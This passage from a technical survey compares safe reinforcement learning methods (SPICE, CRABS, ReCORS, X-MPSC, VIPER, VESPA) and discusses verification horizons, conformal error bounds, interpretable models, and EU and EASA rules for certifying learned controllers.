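SPICE, the method that Wang and Zhu compared with VELM, avoids bounding the whole network. Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2023), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, consider the calculation they need to be intractable for a complex model such as a deep network. SPICE replaces the model near the current state x and proposed action u with a linear approximation:

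x' = Ax + Bu + c + e

Each component of e lies between −ε and ε to cover the error. SPICE then works backward from the safety property to find the weakest precondition, which is the least restrictive condition on the upcoming actions that guarantees safety over the next few steps.

In Anderson and colleagues' example, a car has a speed limit of 1 and is travelling at 0.9. An acceleration a changes its speed by 0.1a, and each step adds an error of up to 0.01. Let a₀ and a₁ be the next two accelerations. With both errors at their worst, the car respects the limit if

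0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1 and 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1

These conditions simplify to a₀ ≤ 0.9 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8. If the controller proposes a₀ = 1, the shield replaces it with the nearest value that leaves a safe second action. That value is 0.8 if the car cannot brake and 0.9 if it can brake slightly at the next step. Because all the conditions are linear, a standard optimization program finds the replacement quickly enough to use during training.

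Anderson and colleagues counted safety violations during training on ten simulated tasks. On average, SPICE had 89 percent fewer than CPO, a method that learns without a dynamics model and limits expected harm. It had 73 percent fewer than a version of the same program whose shield used a neural network to predict the long-term danger of each action. The results varied widely between tasks. For the car in the valley, SPICE had 6 violations and the alternatives had more than 2,300 each. In adaptive cruise control, SPICE had 286 violations and the version with the neural shield had 137.

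SPICE looks only five steps ahead, so it can miss a danger that develops slowly. Looking further ahead sometimes made training less safe, because the model's errors accumulate over a longer horizon until no sequence of actions satisfies the conditions. SPICE then falls back on a simple controller that cannot always keep the system safe.

The method accepts a neural model, but the program in these experiments fitted a piecewise linear one, so the results do not show how well a linear approximation works for a neural network. If Wang and Zhu ran the same program, their comparison with VELM did not test a neural model either.

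### CRABS: a learned barrier without a formal check

A barrier function can cover all future time, so it avoids SPICE's short horizon. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2021) presents CRABS, an algorithm that trains a barrier function as a neural network. It reverses the signs in the earlier definition, so the certified set contains the states where the function is at least zero, and the controller must keep the system in that set.

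CRABS repeatedly trains a barrier function for the current controller and dynamics model, collects data with the certified controller as a safeguard, refits the dynamics model, and improves the controller while requiring it to keep the system in the certified set. The dynamics model must be calibrated, meaning that its error range contains the true next state.

To train the barrier function, the program searches the certified set for states from which the system could leave the set under some dynamics in the error range. It then adjusts the function to remove these counterexamples. An additional term in the training objective favours a larger certified set, so that the learner can explore more states.

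Luo and Ma tested CRABS on tasks with two to four state variables and reported no safety violations during training. Earlier methods needed hundreds of violations to earn reasonable rewards on the same tasks. But CRABS searches for counterexamples instead of formally checking the finished barrier function, and the search can miss a small region where the function fails. The safety result also depends on how well the dynamics model is calibrated.

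### Training that lengthens the verified horizon

Wu and colleagues combine a neural dynamics model with a formal check of every starting state. They require a proof over a fixed number of steps, K, instead of all future time. They acknowledge that this guarantee is weaker, but proofs for all future time have been very hard to obtain for anything beyond simple dynamics.

Their program starts with a controller from an ordinary safe reinforcement learning algorithm and divides the starting states into small boxes. In the first stage, it tries to verify safety after one step from every box. It continues training on the boxes that fail, until all of them pass or it reaches a limit on the number of attempts. Each later stage repeats this process with a horizon one step longer.

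A controller that improves at step 20 may become unsafe at step 8. The program therefore stores any box whose reachable set came close to the unsafe region at an earlier stage and keeps using that box in training.

The training objective measures how far each reachable box overlaps the unsafe region. For an obstacle between positions a and b and a reachable range from l to u, the penalty is

max(u − a, 0) × max(b − l, 0)

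If an obstacle lies between 2 and 3 and the reachable range is 1 to 2.2, the penalty is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. It falls to zero when the upper end of the range moves to 2. CROWN's bounds are differentiable functions of the controller's weights, so the program can calculate how to change each weight to reduce the penalty, whereas VELM has to estimate these changes from repeated trials.

Calculating derivatives through many steps takes a lot of memory. Wu and colleagues divide the horizon into sections and use the bounds at the end of one section as the starting box for the next, so they need derivatives only through the last section. For lane following over 20 steps, this reduced the time for 20 rounds of training on one box from 186 seconds to 25. Over five steps, it made almost no difference. The intermediate boxes bring back some padding, but Wu and colleagues expect training to keep them tight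 because the objective rewards controllers with small bounds.

Some starting boxes may still fail after all the stages. The program groups these by the type of violation, such as a possible collision with a particular obstacle, and trains a separate copy of the controller for each group. It repeats this until every starting box has a verified controller. At run time, the system looks up the controller for its starting state and uses it for the entire episode. On the hardest problem, a single controller covered 74.7 percent of the starting region, and several together covered all of it.

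### Results on five control problems

Wu and colleagues compared their method with five other safe reinforcement learning methods. The table compares verified horizons and rewards. It also shows the share of the starting region that the other methods could verify over the longer horizon that Wu and colleagues reached. Each figure for the other methods is the best that any of them achieved on that measure.

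| Problem | State variables | Verified horizon, Wu and colleagues | Best verified horizon, other methods | Share verified over the longer horizon, best other method | Reward, Wu and colleagues | Best reward, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 99.8% | 214 | 383 |
| Vehicle among moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 82.6% | 401 | 393 |
| Drone in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 60.4% | 401 | 411 |
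| Drone in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 57.1% | 364 | 374 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 | 41.1% | 122 | 145 |

The verified horizons are roughly four to ten times as long as those of the best alternatives. This ratio overstates the difference for lane following, where one alternative could verify 99.8 percent of the starting region over all 80 steps, but the few boxes that failed cut its horizon to 7 steps. For the drones, much larger shares of the starting region failed verification. None of the alternatives used the verifier during training, so the comparison does not separate the effect of training in stages from the effect of using the verifier in training.

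The loss in reward was largest for lane following, at 44 percent. On three of the other four problems, the reward was within 3 percent of the best alternative or above it. In simulation, the new controllers had no violations over full 500-step episodes from 10 million sampled starting states per problem. On the three-dimensional drone task, even the safest alternative failed from more than a tenth of the starting states.

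The proofs cover a short time. Each step in the drone tasks lasts 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps cover one second of a ten-second episode and 15 steps cover 0.3 seconds. The proofs do not cover the rest of the episode, where testing found no safety violations.

The dynamics models were also very small, with two hidden layers of 6 to 16 neurons each. Wu and colleagues used them to approximate standard equations of motion for cars and drones. The experiments show that a verifier can handle a small neural model over a useful number of steps, but every system tested can be described by a short equation. The proofs also assume that the network matches the true dynamics exactly, with no bound on model error.

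### Conformal prediction

Ma and colleagues use conformal prediction to add an error bound. This statistical technique uses a model's errors on data held back from training to set the width of an error range. It works with any model and makes no assumption about the shape or smoothness of the dynamics.

Suppose an engineer has 99 held-out cases and wants a range that fails at most 10 percent of the time. She calculates the model's error on each case, sorts the errors, and uses the 90th smallest as the half-width of the range. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest held-out error is therefore at least 90 percent. For n held-out cases and a permitted failure rate α, the general rule is to use the error at position

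(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The position cannot be greater than n, so a stricter guarantee requires more data. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 1 percent requires at least 99 held-out cases, and guaranteeing at most 0.1 percent requires at least 999.

The technical condition is exchangeability, which means reordering the old and new cases would not change their joint probability. Nath and colleagues object that data from a system with feedback often violate this condition, because each state depends on the ones before it. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing trajectories instead of successive steps. Trajectories from independent starting states can be exchangeable even if the steps within each one are strongly related. However, a change in the controller or the operating conditions can invalidate the calibration.

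### Combining calibrated errors with reachability analysis

After training, Ma and colleagues' method, ReCORS, runs the learned model from a starting state for t steps and compares the predicted state with the real one. It repeats this for many held-out trajectories to obtain a separate error range for each t. Each range includes all the error built up by step t, so unlike in the lane-keeping example, there is no need to carry a one-step error through the model.

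The ranges must hold at all steps at the same time. One solution is to divide the permitted failure rate among the steps. If the total is 10 percent over 50 steps, the range at each step can fail at most 0.2 percent of the time. With 1,000 held-out trajectories, each range must then be as wide as the second-largest error observed at that step.

A second solution multiplies a trajectory's error at each step by a weight for that step, then uses the largest result as the trajectory's score. Ma and colleagues use 100 trajectories to choose the weights and the other 900 to set the limit on the score. The two methods gave nearly the same result in most tasks, and the simpler one was better in one drone task, although Ma and colleagues had expected the second to give narrower ranges.

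To check a starting state, the program predicts the trajectory from it and surrounds each predicted state with the error range for that step. The starting state passes if none of these ranges touches the unsafe region. When the safety property sets simple limits on individual variables, the program only compares numbers. The size of the network matters much less because the program does not have to bound the network over a range of starting states. Ma and colleagues used networks with three hidden layers of 256 units for the drones.

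A neural network estimates model errors during training so that the error range can be part of the training objective, but it does not set the final ranges. That objective penalizes wide ranges and ranges that miss too many real next states. The dynamics model has its own training objective, which puts extra weight on the variables that appear in the safety limits. Ma and colleagues warn that this weighting may increase the overall prediction error, but in their tests it improved verified safety and the controllers still performed well.

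### The exact guarantee

Checking individual starting states does not cover the states between them. Ma and colleagues therefore draw N starting states at random and count the number m that pass. They state the following lower bound on the probability that an entire trajectory is safe:

P(safe) ≥ (m/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) (1 − α)(1 − δ)

The square root allows for an unusually favourable sample. The factor 1 − α accounts for trajectories that leave their error ranges, and 1 − δ accounts for the remaining chance of a misleading sample.

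In the experiments, N was 2,000, α was 0.1 and δ was 0.05. If all 2,000 starting states pass, the bound is

(1 − 0.030) × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.83

The strongest guarantee these settings allow is therefore 83 percent, so violations could still occur in about one episode in six. A guarantee of 99 percent is possible with stricter settings. With α and δ both at 0.001, for example, it would take about 60,000 sampled starting states, all of which would have to pass.

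The theorem also assumes that the error ranges hold with probability 1 − α from every starting state. Conformal prediction guarantees this only on average, so the ranges could hold almost always from most starting states but fail often from a few. A proof that assumes only average coverage would subtract α instead of multiplying by 1 − α. When every starting state passes, the change lowers the bound only from 82.9 to 82.6 percent.

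A more serious objection is that ordinary testing can give a stronger result from the same data. The 1,000 held-out trajectories are episodes of the same controller in the actual environment. If none of them contained a violation, the probability of a violation would be below 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Unlike a count of failures, though, ReCORS gives a separate result for each starting state, which could help an operator decide where to start, and it gives the training algorithm a measure of how close the controller is to passing.

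### What ReCORS achieved

Ma and colleagues tested ReCORS in seven simulated environments against five other safe reinforcement learning methods. In CartPole, ReCORS kept a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. None of the alternatives had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. On the drone tasks, only the alternatives that stayed almost in place had comparable guarantees.

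ReCORS was tested in two environments more complex than any in Wu and colleagues' experiments. In one, a simulated car drives to a goal among hazards, and its controller receives 72 numbers from sensors at each step. In the other, a two-legged runner must move quickly without exceeding a speed limit, and its controller receives 17 numbers. ReCORS had better verified safety than the alternatives in both. Two of the alternatives earned more reward with the runner, but one of them had the worst safety record of any method.

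These results support the claim that neural models can extend formal analysis to systems that would be hard to describe with a short equation. However, training used 1 million interactions for CartPole and 9 million for each of the two complex environments, while Arora and colleagues' CartPole equation took only 30 steps of data. ReCORS does not protect the system during training, which begins with random actions. Its guarantee applies to the finished controller and assumes that the controller can observe the full state.

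### Checking actions against several networks

Another way to estimate a neural model's error is to train several networks and see how much they disagree. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) uses five small networks in a method called X-MPSC. Each network predicts the next state and its uncertainty. When the learning controller proposes an action, a planner looks for the closest action after which it can continue safely for several steps.

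The plan must satisfy the safety limits under all five networks and end in a set of states that the program treats as safe. If the planner finds no such plan, the system continues with the previous one. An engineer provides a simple safe controller to collect the first data, less than three minutes of operation at 50 steps per second. The set of states treated as safe then grows as the program gathers more data.

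On four simulated tasks with 2 to 12 state variables, X-MPSC generally had far fewer violations than other methods. Adding a physical model whose parameters were off by 20 percent reduced violations by about a factor of ten and eliminated them for the pendulum. This suggests that limited accuracy was one reason the networks alone had more violations.

The safety argument depends on the assumption that the networks' predictions together capture the real trajectory. Agreement between the networks does not prove this, because they can share a mistake, as can the groups of models in SINDy-RL. The planner also approximates how errors spread and sometimes finds no solution, which happened in about 39 percent of steps in the worst case on a robot arm task. To keep the planning fast enough, Gronauer and colleagues used at most 20 neurons in each hidden layer.

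### What engineers give up

Even a small neural model is hard to relate to the physical system. The dynamics network for Wu and colleagues' planar drone has only two hidden layers of six neurons, but none of its more than one hundred weights is the drone's mass. The equations of motion for such a drone contain the mass, the rotational inertia and the distance to the rotors as separate numbers. If the drone has to carry a parcel, an engineer with the equations can change the mass and repeat the verification, while one with only the network has to collect new flight data and retrain it.

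A person also cannot inspect the network for a missing effect or a term with the wrong sign. Supporters of neural models can reply that verification does not depend on understanding the model, and that a measured error bound is better evidence of accuracy than a plausible formula. But a bound measured over many trajectories does not show which physical effect the model gets wrong, or in which untested conditions the error would grow.

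The statistical methods also give only probabilistic guarantees. Wu and colleagues prove exact statements about a network, while Ma and colleagues' guarantee holds with a certain probability for the system that produced the data. Adding a calibrated error range to every step of Wu and colleagues' calculation would connect their proofs to a real machine, but the reachable sets would be wider, the verified horizons would probably be shorter, and the result would hold only with the probability that the calibration supports.

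## What interpretability adds to certification

An authority that certifies a controller has to accept the safety property and the model as well as the proof. Interpretability combines two advantages, structure and readability, and a model can have one without the other. Supporters of readable models often treat them as a single advantage that helps with the whole argument.

A verifier can exploit a model's structure, meaning its mathematical form, whether or not anyone understands the formula. For example, a linear rule maps a box of states exactly to another simple shape, and a short polynomial suits the Taylor models in VELM's verifier. Readability lets someone who knows the machine relate the model's parts to it, notice a mistake, correct it and take responsibility for the result.

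VELM's backup controller for CartPole has plenty of structure, since it is linear at every step, but an engineer would learn very little from its 1,000 coefficients. The rule x' = 4x(1 − x) is easy to read but hard to verify, because for x between 0 and 1 it roughly doubles small differences at each step. Even with exact arithmetic, an interval of starting values 0.001 wide spreads over most of the range in about ten steps.

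Structure makes the proof easier. Readability could help a certification authority judge the property and the model, because a person can compare both with what they know about the machine.

### A learned CartPole equation, term by term

Wang and Zhu print the equations that VELM learned for CartPole. Let θ be the pole's angle, ω its angular velocity, v the cart's velocity and u the push. The equation for the pole's next angular velocity, leaving out the error range, is

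ω' = ω − (0.029u + (0.001v + 0.002ω² + 0.001ω − 0.02) sin θ) cos θ + 0.3 cos(θ − 1.58)

CartPole is a simulation, so its true equations are available for comparison. OCaml's *package fehu* contains a copy of them. With the standard constants (a cart of mass 1, a pole of mass 0.1 and half-length 0.5, and gravity of 9.8), the pole's angular acceleration is

α = (9.8 sin θ − q cos θ) / (0.5 × (4/3 − 0.1 cos²θ / 1.1)), with q = (u + 0.05ω² sin θ) / 1.1

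Each time step lasts 0.02 seconds, so ω changes by 0.02α. When the pole is nearly upright, cos θ is close to 1 and the denominator is about 0.621. One unit of push then changes ω by −0.02 / (1.1 × 0.621) = −0.0293. Gravity changes it by 0.02 × 9.8 sin θ / 0.621 = 0.316 sin θ.

The push is easy to find in the learned equation, where its coefficient is −0.029. Gravity is harder to find because the search split it between two terms. A trigonometric identity gives

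0.3 cos(θ − 1.58) = 0.300 sin θ − 0.0028 cos θ

The other part of gravity is 0.02 sin θ cos θ, which is close to 0.02 sin θ for a nearly upright pole. The two parts add up to 0.32 sin θ, about 1 percent more than the true value. The table compares these and some other effects, including two from the learned equation for the cart's velocity.

| Change in one time step, pole nearly upright | Standard equations | Learned equations |
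|---|---|---|
| Pole's angular velocity, due to the push | −0.0293u | −0.029u |
| Pole's angular velocity, due to gravity | 0.316 sin θ | 0.32 sin θ |
| Pole's angular velocity, due to its own rotation | −0.0015ω² sin θ | −0.002ω² sin θ |
| Cart's velocity, due to the push | 0.0195u | 0.019u |
| Cart's velocity, due to the leaning pole | −0.0143 sin θ | −0.015 sin θ |
| Pole's angular velocity, upright and at rest with no push | 0 | −0.0028 |

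The last row shows a flaw in the learned model. Applying the identity left a term of −0.0028 cos θ, which makes an upright pole start to fall to one side even when nothing pushes the cart. Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the official description of the task, specifies a frictionless track and a fixed push to the left or right. The mirror image of any possible motion is therefore also possible, so an upright pole at rest should not start to fall to either side unless the cart is pushed.

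Rounding in the printed equation does not explain the drift. The drift would vanish if 1.58 were π/2 (about 1.571), but any number that rounds to 1.58 is at least 1.575, which still leaves a drift of about 0.001 or more per step. In the learned model, the pole balances about half a degree from vertical.

A reader can apply the same symmetry to the other terms. Swapping left and right reverses the signs of θ, ω, v and u, so it should reverse the sign of every term in the equation for ω. The ω² sin θ term passes. The v sin θ and ω sin θ terms fail, because both factors change sign and their product stays the same. The v sin θ term also contradicts basic mechanics, since a steady speed along a frictionless track cannot affect how the pole falls.

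VELM's proof can be valid even if nobody notices these flaws, because the error bound ε has to cover the drift along with every other error, but the predicted ranges are wider than necessary. When the pole leans by 0.2 radians, the limit in one version of the task, the drift is nearly three times as large as the error in the gravity term. An engineer could replace 0.3 cos(θ − 1.58) with 0.3 sin θ, delete the two terms that break the symmetry and refit the remaining coefficients. If this correction were wrong, the new model would fit the data worse and need a larger ε.

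### How much of this depends on reading the equation

A tester could find the same drift in a neural network by entering the state of an upright pole at rest and looking at the prediction. She could also compare the network's predictions for many states and their mirror images, or use a network whose design guarantees the symmetry. Finding the drift requires some knowledge of physics but not, strictly, a readable model.

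Reading a model's equations helps more with flaws that nobody thought to test for. A reader can ask why each term is there, and so may notice a term that makes the cart's speed affect the pole, which few testers would check. A conclusion about a term also applies to every state, whereas a test covers only the states that someone enters.

An equation can also show what a model leaves out. The formula for the WAM arm's fifth joint contains only the joint's velocity and has no terms for gravity or inertia, so an engineer can expect it to fail when the joint holds a load or accelerates sharply.

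Even so, the CartPole equation is less readable than its length suggests. Someone who does not know the identity might mistake 0.3 cos(θ − 1.58) for an unfamiliar force, when it is most of the effect of gravity. The coefficients also combine several physical quantities. For example, 0.029 depends on both masses and the pole's length, so an engineer predicting the effect of a heavier pole still needs the textbook formula.

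The CartPole example is also unusually favourable because the correct equations are known. For a new machine, a reviewer has only general principles such as symmetry and conservation of energy to check against, and a wrong equation can satisfy all of them and look convincing.

### Decision trees as controllers

A controller can be interpretable even if the dynamics model is not. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a pole's angle is below a certain value, and each path ends in an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses trees because their structure makes them easy to verify. If every test compares one variable with a number, all the states that lead to the same end point form a box.

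The VIPER algorithm first trains a neural network by reinforcement learning and then trains a decision tree to imitate it. While the tree controls the system, the network labels each state reached with the action it would have chosen, and VIPER fits a new tree to all the labelled states. VIPER gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward, which lets it use a smaller tree. In the video game Pong, it matched the network's perfect score with 769 nodes, while an earlier algorithm without the weighting needed 7,967.

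Bastani and colleagues measured how much they could change a game state before a decision tree controller chose a different action, which took less than three seconds for each of five states. For a neural network controller, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of those states and did not finish within an hour on the fifth. The tree's structure makes verification fast even though hardly anyone could follow its 769 nodes. The tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes.

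Readability mattered in a simpler version of Pong, in which the player uses a paddle at the bottom of a box to keep a bouncing ball from getting past. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 test games, but the verifier found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball.

Bastani and colleagues examined this counterexample by hand and saw that the tree was choosing a clearly poor action in one region of states. They added a node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in that region. They also found that lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 solved the problem without changing the tree. They proved that with either repair, the controller never loses as long as the ball has a certain minimum vertical speed. Each verification took about five seconds.

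The repair depended on the tree being readable. A person could change the action in one region and be sure that the controller stayed the same everywhere else, which is very hard to do by editing a network's weights. The verifier found the fault without anyone reading the tree, and verifiers for neural networks can produce counterexamples too. Studying a counterexample can also lead to a change in the machine instead of the controller, as with the longer paddle.

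The original neural network did not have this fault, so the conversion to a tree introduced it. Bastani and colleagues point out that they could not tell whether the network had other faults.

### Repairing a tree without reading it

VIPER's proof for CartPole used a tree with only three nodes, covered ten steps and replaced the equations of motion with a linear approximation. All six CartPole trees that failed verification over 200 steps pass when checked over ten. König and colleagues therefore developed VESPA, which verifies over longer horizons and uses the failures to retrain the tree automatically.

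When a reachable set touches the unsafe region, VESPA traces the violating part backward through the actions that led to it. For CartPole, it goes back ten steps, because the controller can't learn to avoid a fall from states where the pole has already fallen too far. It then continues training, starting half of the episodes from the regions it found and half from the usual starting states. After each round, the verifier checks the new tree, and VESPA keeps it only if the proof covers at least as many steps as before.

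VESPA raised the average verified horizon on CartPole from 63.8 steps to at least 92.7. A comparison version that ran the same loop but always trained from the usual starting states reached at least 85.2. Most of the gain therefore came from repeated training and checking, but the counterexamples made it faster. VESPA reached 85 steps after two rounds, and the comparison version needed ten.

No controller passed verification for all 200 steps. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs, so the true safe horizons may be longer. The average reward fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. König and colleagues suggest that it fell because training episodes ended at step 200, while the reward covered 500 steps.

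The results were better for the car in the valley, which has to reach its goal within 200 steps. None of the 12 original trees passed, and on average the verifier could prove success from only 56 percent of the starting region. After up to five rounds, VESPA had a complete proof in 53 of 60 runs, while the comparison version had one in 46. The average reward had risen from 84 to 92.

These repairs use a tree's structure but do not require a person to understand the tree. König and colleagues also tested pruned trees, which choose the same actions with fewer nodes and are easier to read, and found that pruning had no systematic effect on verification or repair. Wu and colleagues use a verifier's results to train neural network controllers, so automatic repair does not require a tree, although a tree's boxes make the calculations simpler.

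A person would still have to decide whether the repaired controller is acceptable. On CartPole, a longer proof came with a lower reward, and verification cannot establish whether that tradeoff is worthwhile.

### Explaining why a shield blocks an action

A shield can be provably correct and still be hard for its users to understand. Many shields for finite models are tables that list the permitted actions in each state without the reasons for permitting them. A driver whose car won't change lanes would want to know why, and so would an assessor judging whether the shield is too strict or too lax.

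In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) generate explanations from the same finite model and safety property they use to build the shield. For each state and action, a model checker calculates the risk of a violation if the system takes that action and then always chooses the safest one available. The engineer sets the highest acceptable risk. A state is unsafe if it already violates the property; otherwise, it is safe if every action stays within the risk limit, critical if only some do, and dangerous if none do.

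The explanation has three levels. For example, suppose a vehicle is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and the driver asks why the vehicle may not keep its speed:

- A decision tree shows that the state is critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away.
- A second tree, for critical states of this type, shows that braking is the only safe action when the distance is less than 5 metres.
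- A diagram of possible futures shows that keeping the speed would take the vehicle to position 5, after which it would hit the obstacle within two steps even if it braked.

When outcomes are random, the diagram shows the most likely paths to failure. In one test, an agent crosses a frozen lake and slips in the wrong direction 5 percent of the time. The permitted risk of falling into a hole is 7.5 percent. For one blocked move, the diagram shows paths into a hole with a total probability of 8 percent, which exceeds the limit and justifies blocking the move.

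The table gives the sizes of each shield and its explanations. The single tree represents the whole shield. The last column is an average, because the second level has a separate tree for each group of states.

| Task | Entries in the shield's table | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes at level 1 | Nodes at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
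| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |
| Aircraft taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Aircraft taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

In the largest task, a single tree reduces more than 232,000 entries to 555 nodes. Splitting the explanation into levels reduces this to about 100 nodes in total for any one situation. At a fixed speed, the single tree is already small and the levels make little difference.

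The trees are small partly because an engineer supplied useful variables, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle or hole. The program can use raw coordinates, but the trees then often need many more questions to describe the same danger. Rieder and colleagues hope to find such variables automatically in future work.

The first tree classifies every state in the model correctly, so it represents the shield exactly on those states. Its accuracy still depends on the model. If the model assumes that the brakes work better than they do, the tree will clearly explain an unsafe decision. But a readable rule may help someone notice the error. An experienced driver can judge whether 5 metres is enough room to keep going at a given speed, which she could not do from a table with 232,000 entries.

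There is no evidence yet from users that the explanations help. Rieder and colleagues measured explainability only by the number of nodes and name a user study as future work. Such a study would need to test whether people who see the explanations predict the shield's decisions better or find more of its errors. Because a small tree could increase people's confidence without improving their judgement, the study should also check whether a clear explanation makes them trust a faulty shield.

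### A readable maintenance system without a safety proof

*Hierarchical Framework for Interpretable and Probabilistic Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher, 2023) uses a probabilistic model to decide when to replace an aircraft engine. The data come from C-MAPSS, a NASA simulation of turbofan engines that run until they fail. After each flight, the system can keep the engine in service or replace it.

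The model is a hidden Markov model, in which the engine is always in one of a small number of health states that nobody can observe directly. Each state tends to produce certain sensor readings and has certain probabilities of leading to each of the others. Abbas and colleagues use an input-output version with 15 states. It also takes the flight conditions into account, because a reading that is normal during one kind of flight may indicate a fault during another.

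The hidden Markov model monitors the engine throughout its life, but the reinforcement learning controller acts only when the model estimates that the engine is in a state close to failure. Until then, the system follows a default rule. The controller therefore trains on the few flights where its decision matters, rather than on the thousands where the right action is to do nothing.

The training objective accounts for safety by adding a failure cost to the replacement cost of 100. In preliminary tests of a simpler learner, 45 percent of engines failed when the added cost was 25, 5 percent when it was 500, and none when it was 1,000. Abbas and colleagues chose 1,000 for the main experiments.

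In tests on engines that flew under six different operating conditions, the full system cost 0.69 per flight. The ideal policy, replacing each engine one flight before failure, would cost 0.64, and waiting for every engine to fail would cost 7.02. The system had no failures and replaced engines an average of 6.4 flights before they would have failed. A learner that received only the sensor readings let 20 percent of engines fail. Another learner, which always received the hidden Markov model's output, also prevented failures but replaced engines 23 flights early.

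The results do not support the abstract's claim of superior performance over earlier work. An earlier method with a different probabilistic model also had no failures and came slightly closer to the ideal cost, scoring 0.96 out of 1 compared with 0.94. The two methods used different random selections of engines, so the difference may not be meaningful. Elsewhere, Abbas and colleagues call the performance comparable and present interpretability as the added benefit.

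To explain a warning, the program calculates which sensors contributed most to the model's choice of health state. In a data set with two types of failure, the model placed failing engines in two states. One was associated mainly with the bypass ratio, the share of air that flows around the engine's core, and the other with pressure and fuel readings. Abbas and colleagues interpreted the first as a worn fan and the second as a worn compressor. In a data set with only one type of failure, the model placed failing engines in only one state.

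These interpretations are plausible but unconfirmed, because the data do not record how each engine failed. They could still help a mechanic. If a warning points to the compressor, she knows where to look, and if she finds the compressor in good condition, she has learned something about the model.

None of this proves the system is safe. Abbas and colleagues assume that the probabilistic model is perfectly trained and always gives the learner the exact state. Even if 50 engines all pass a test, the true failure rate could still be almost 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

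A verifier could use the model's structure, which is a small number of states with known transition probabilities. With a simple rule, such as replacing the engine as soon as it enters a certain state, a model checker could calculate the probability that the engine fails before it is replaced. The actual learner is a neural network that works from raw sensor readings, which makes this calculation much harder.

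### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in Chapter III, Section 2. Such a system must be transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The people who oversee it must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, and to override or stop it. The provider must manage risks, keep technical documentation and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The Act's definition of an AI system does not exclude any training method, so it can cover reinforcement learning.

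These rules require explanations that people can use, but they do not require a model made of readable equations or a formal proof. A neural network with good documentation, thorough tests and a clear display for its operator might therefore meet them. An engineer could offer a readable model or a proof as evidence, but the Act does not specify how much weight an assessor should give either.

For aircraft, these requirements take effect mainly through aviation law. Article 108 of the Act identifies the areas where aviation rules must take them into account. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, has responded by proposing detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07). According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and applies to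 systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2).

EASA published the proposal in November 2025 for three months of public consultation. It is not binding in this form. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to apply the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA's first proposal covers only supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA intends to add reinforcement learning, hybrid systems and generative AI later. A manufacturer therefore cannot yet use the proposed specifications to show that a controller trained by reinforcement learning is acceptable, however readable the controller is.

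EASA also publishes non-binding guidance, including a concept paper on machine learning whose second issue covers Levels 1 and 2. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* dates that issue to 6 March 2024 and lists a third issue and a wider technical scope among the plans for 2024 to 2027. The guidance separates explanations for engineers and investigators from explanations for the people who operate the system. The CartPole equation would belong to the first group, because an engineer can study it before certification or after an accident. A pilot has no time to study an equation and would need something closer to the short answers that Rieder and colleagues generate.

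The proposed specifications cover only supervised and unsupervised learning, so an engineer might be able to apply them to the dynamics model in a model-based system but not to the controller. Fitting a dynamics model to recorded transitions is supervised learning, because each recorded state and action comes with the correct next state. This is true of symbolic regression, Gaussian processes and neural networks. The controller, which trains inside the model, uses reinforcement learning.

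VIPER is harder to classify. Its tree comes from supervised learning, but the training examples come from a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. An assessor could examine and verify the finished tree without relying on the network. It is unclear from the published statements about the proposal's scope whether EASA would accept that argument.

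## How model complexity limits verification

Wang and Zhu chose short equations partly because they expected proofs about them to cover more steps than proofs about neural networks. Similarly, Manganaris and colleagues write that the growth in complexity that made learned robot controllers useful also appears to limit how much confidence anyone can have in them. Whether simpler models are easier to verify depends on what counts as simple, because a model with few variables and a short formula can still behave in complicated ways.

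### Safety questions that no algorithm can answer

A safety question is decidable if some algorithm gives the right answer for every model in a class, however long it takes. If the question is undecidable, no such algorithm exists, though engineers may still prove that a particular model in the class is safe.

The classic results concern hybrid automata, which combine a finite number of modes with variables that change continuously. In a water tank, for example, the modes are the positions of a valve and the variable is the water level. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, studied rectangular automata, in which each mode sets a range for how fast each variable can change. In their example, the water level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second in one mode and rises by 1 to 3 in the other. They proved that an algorithm can decide whether such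 a system ever reaches a given set of states, as long as it meets two conditions:

- It never compares two variables whose rates have different ranges.
- Whenever the range for a variable's rate changes, the system resets that variable.

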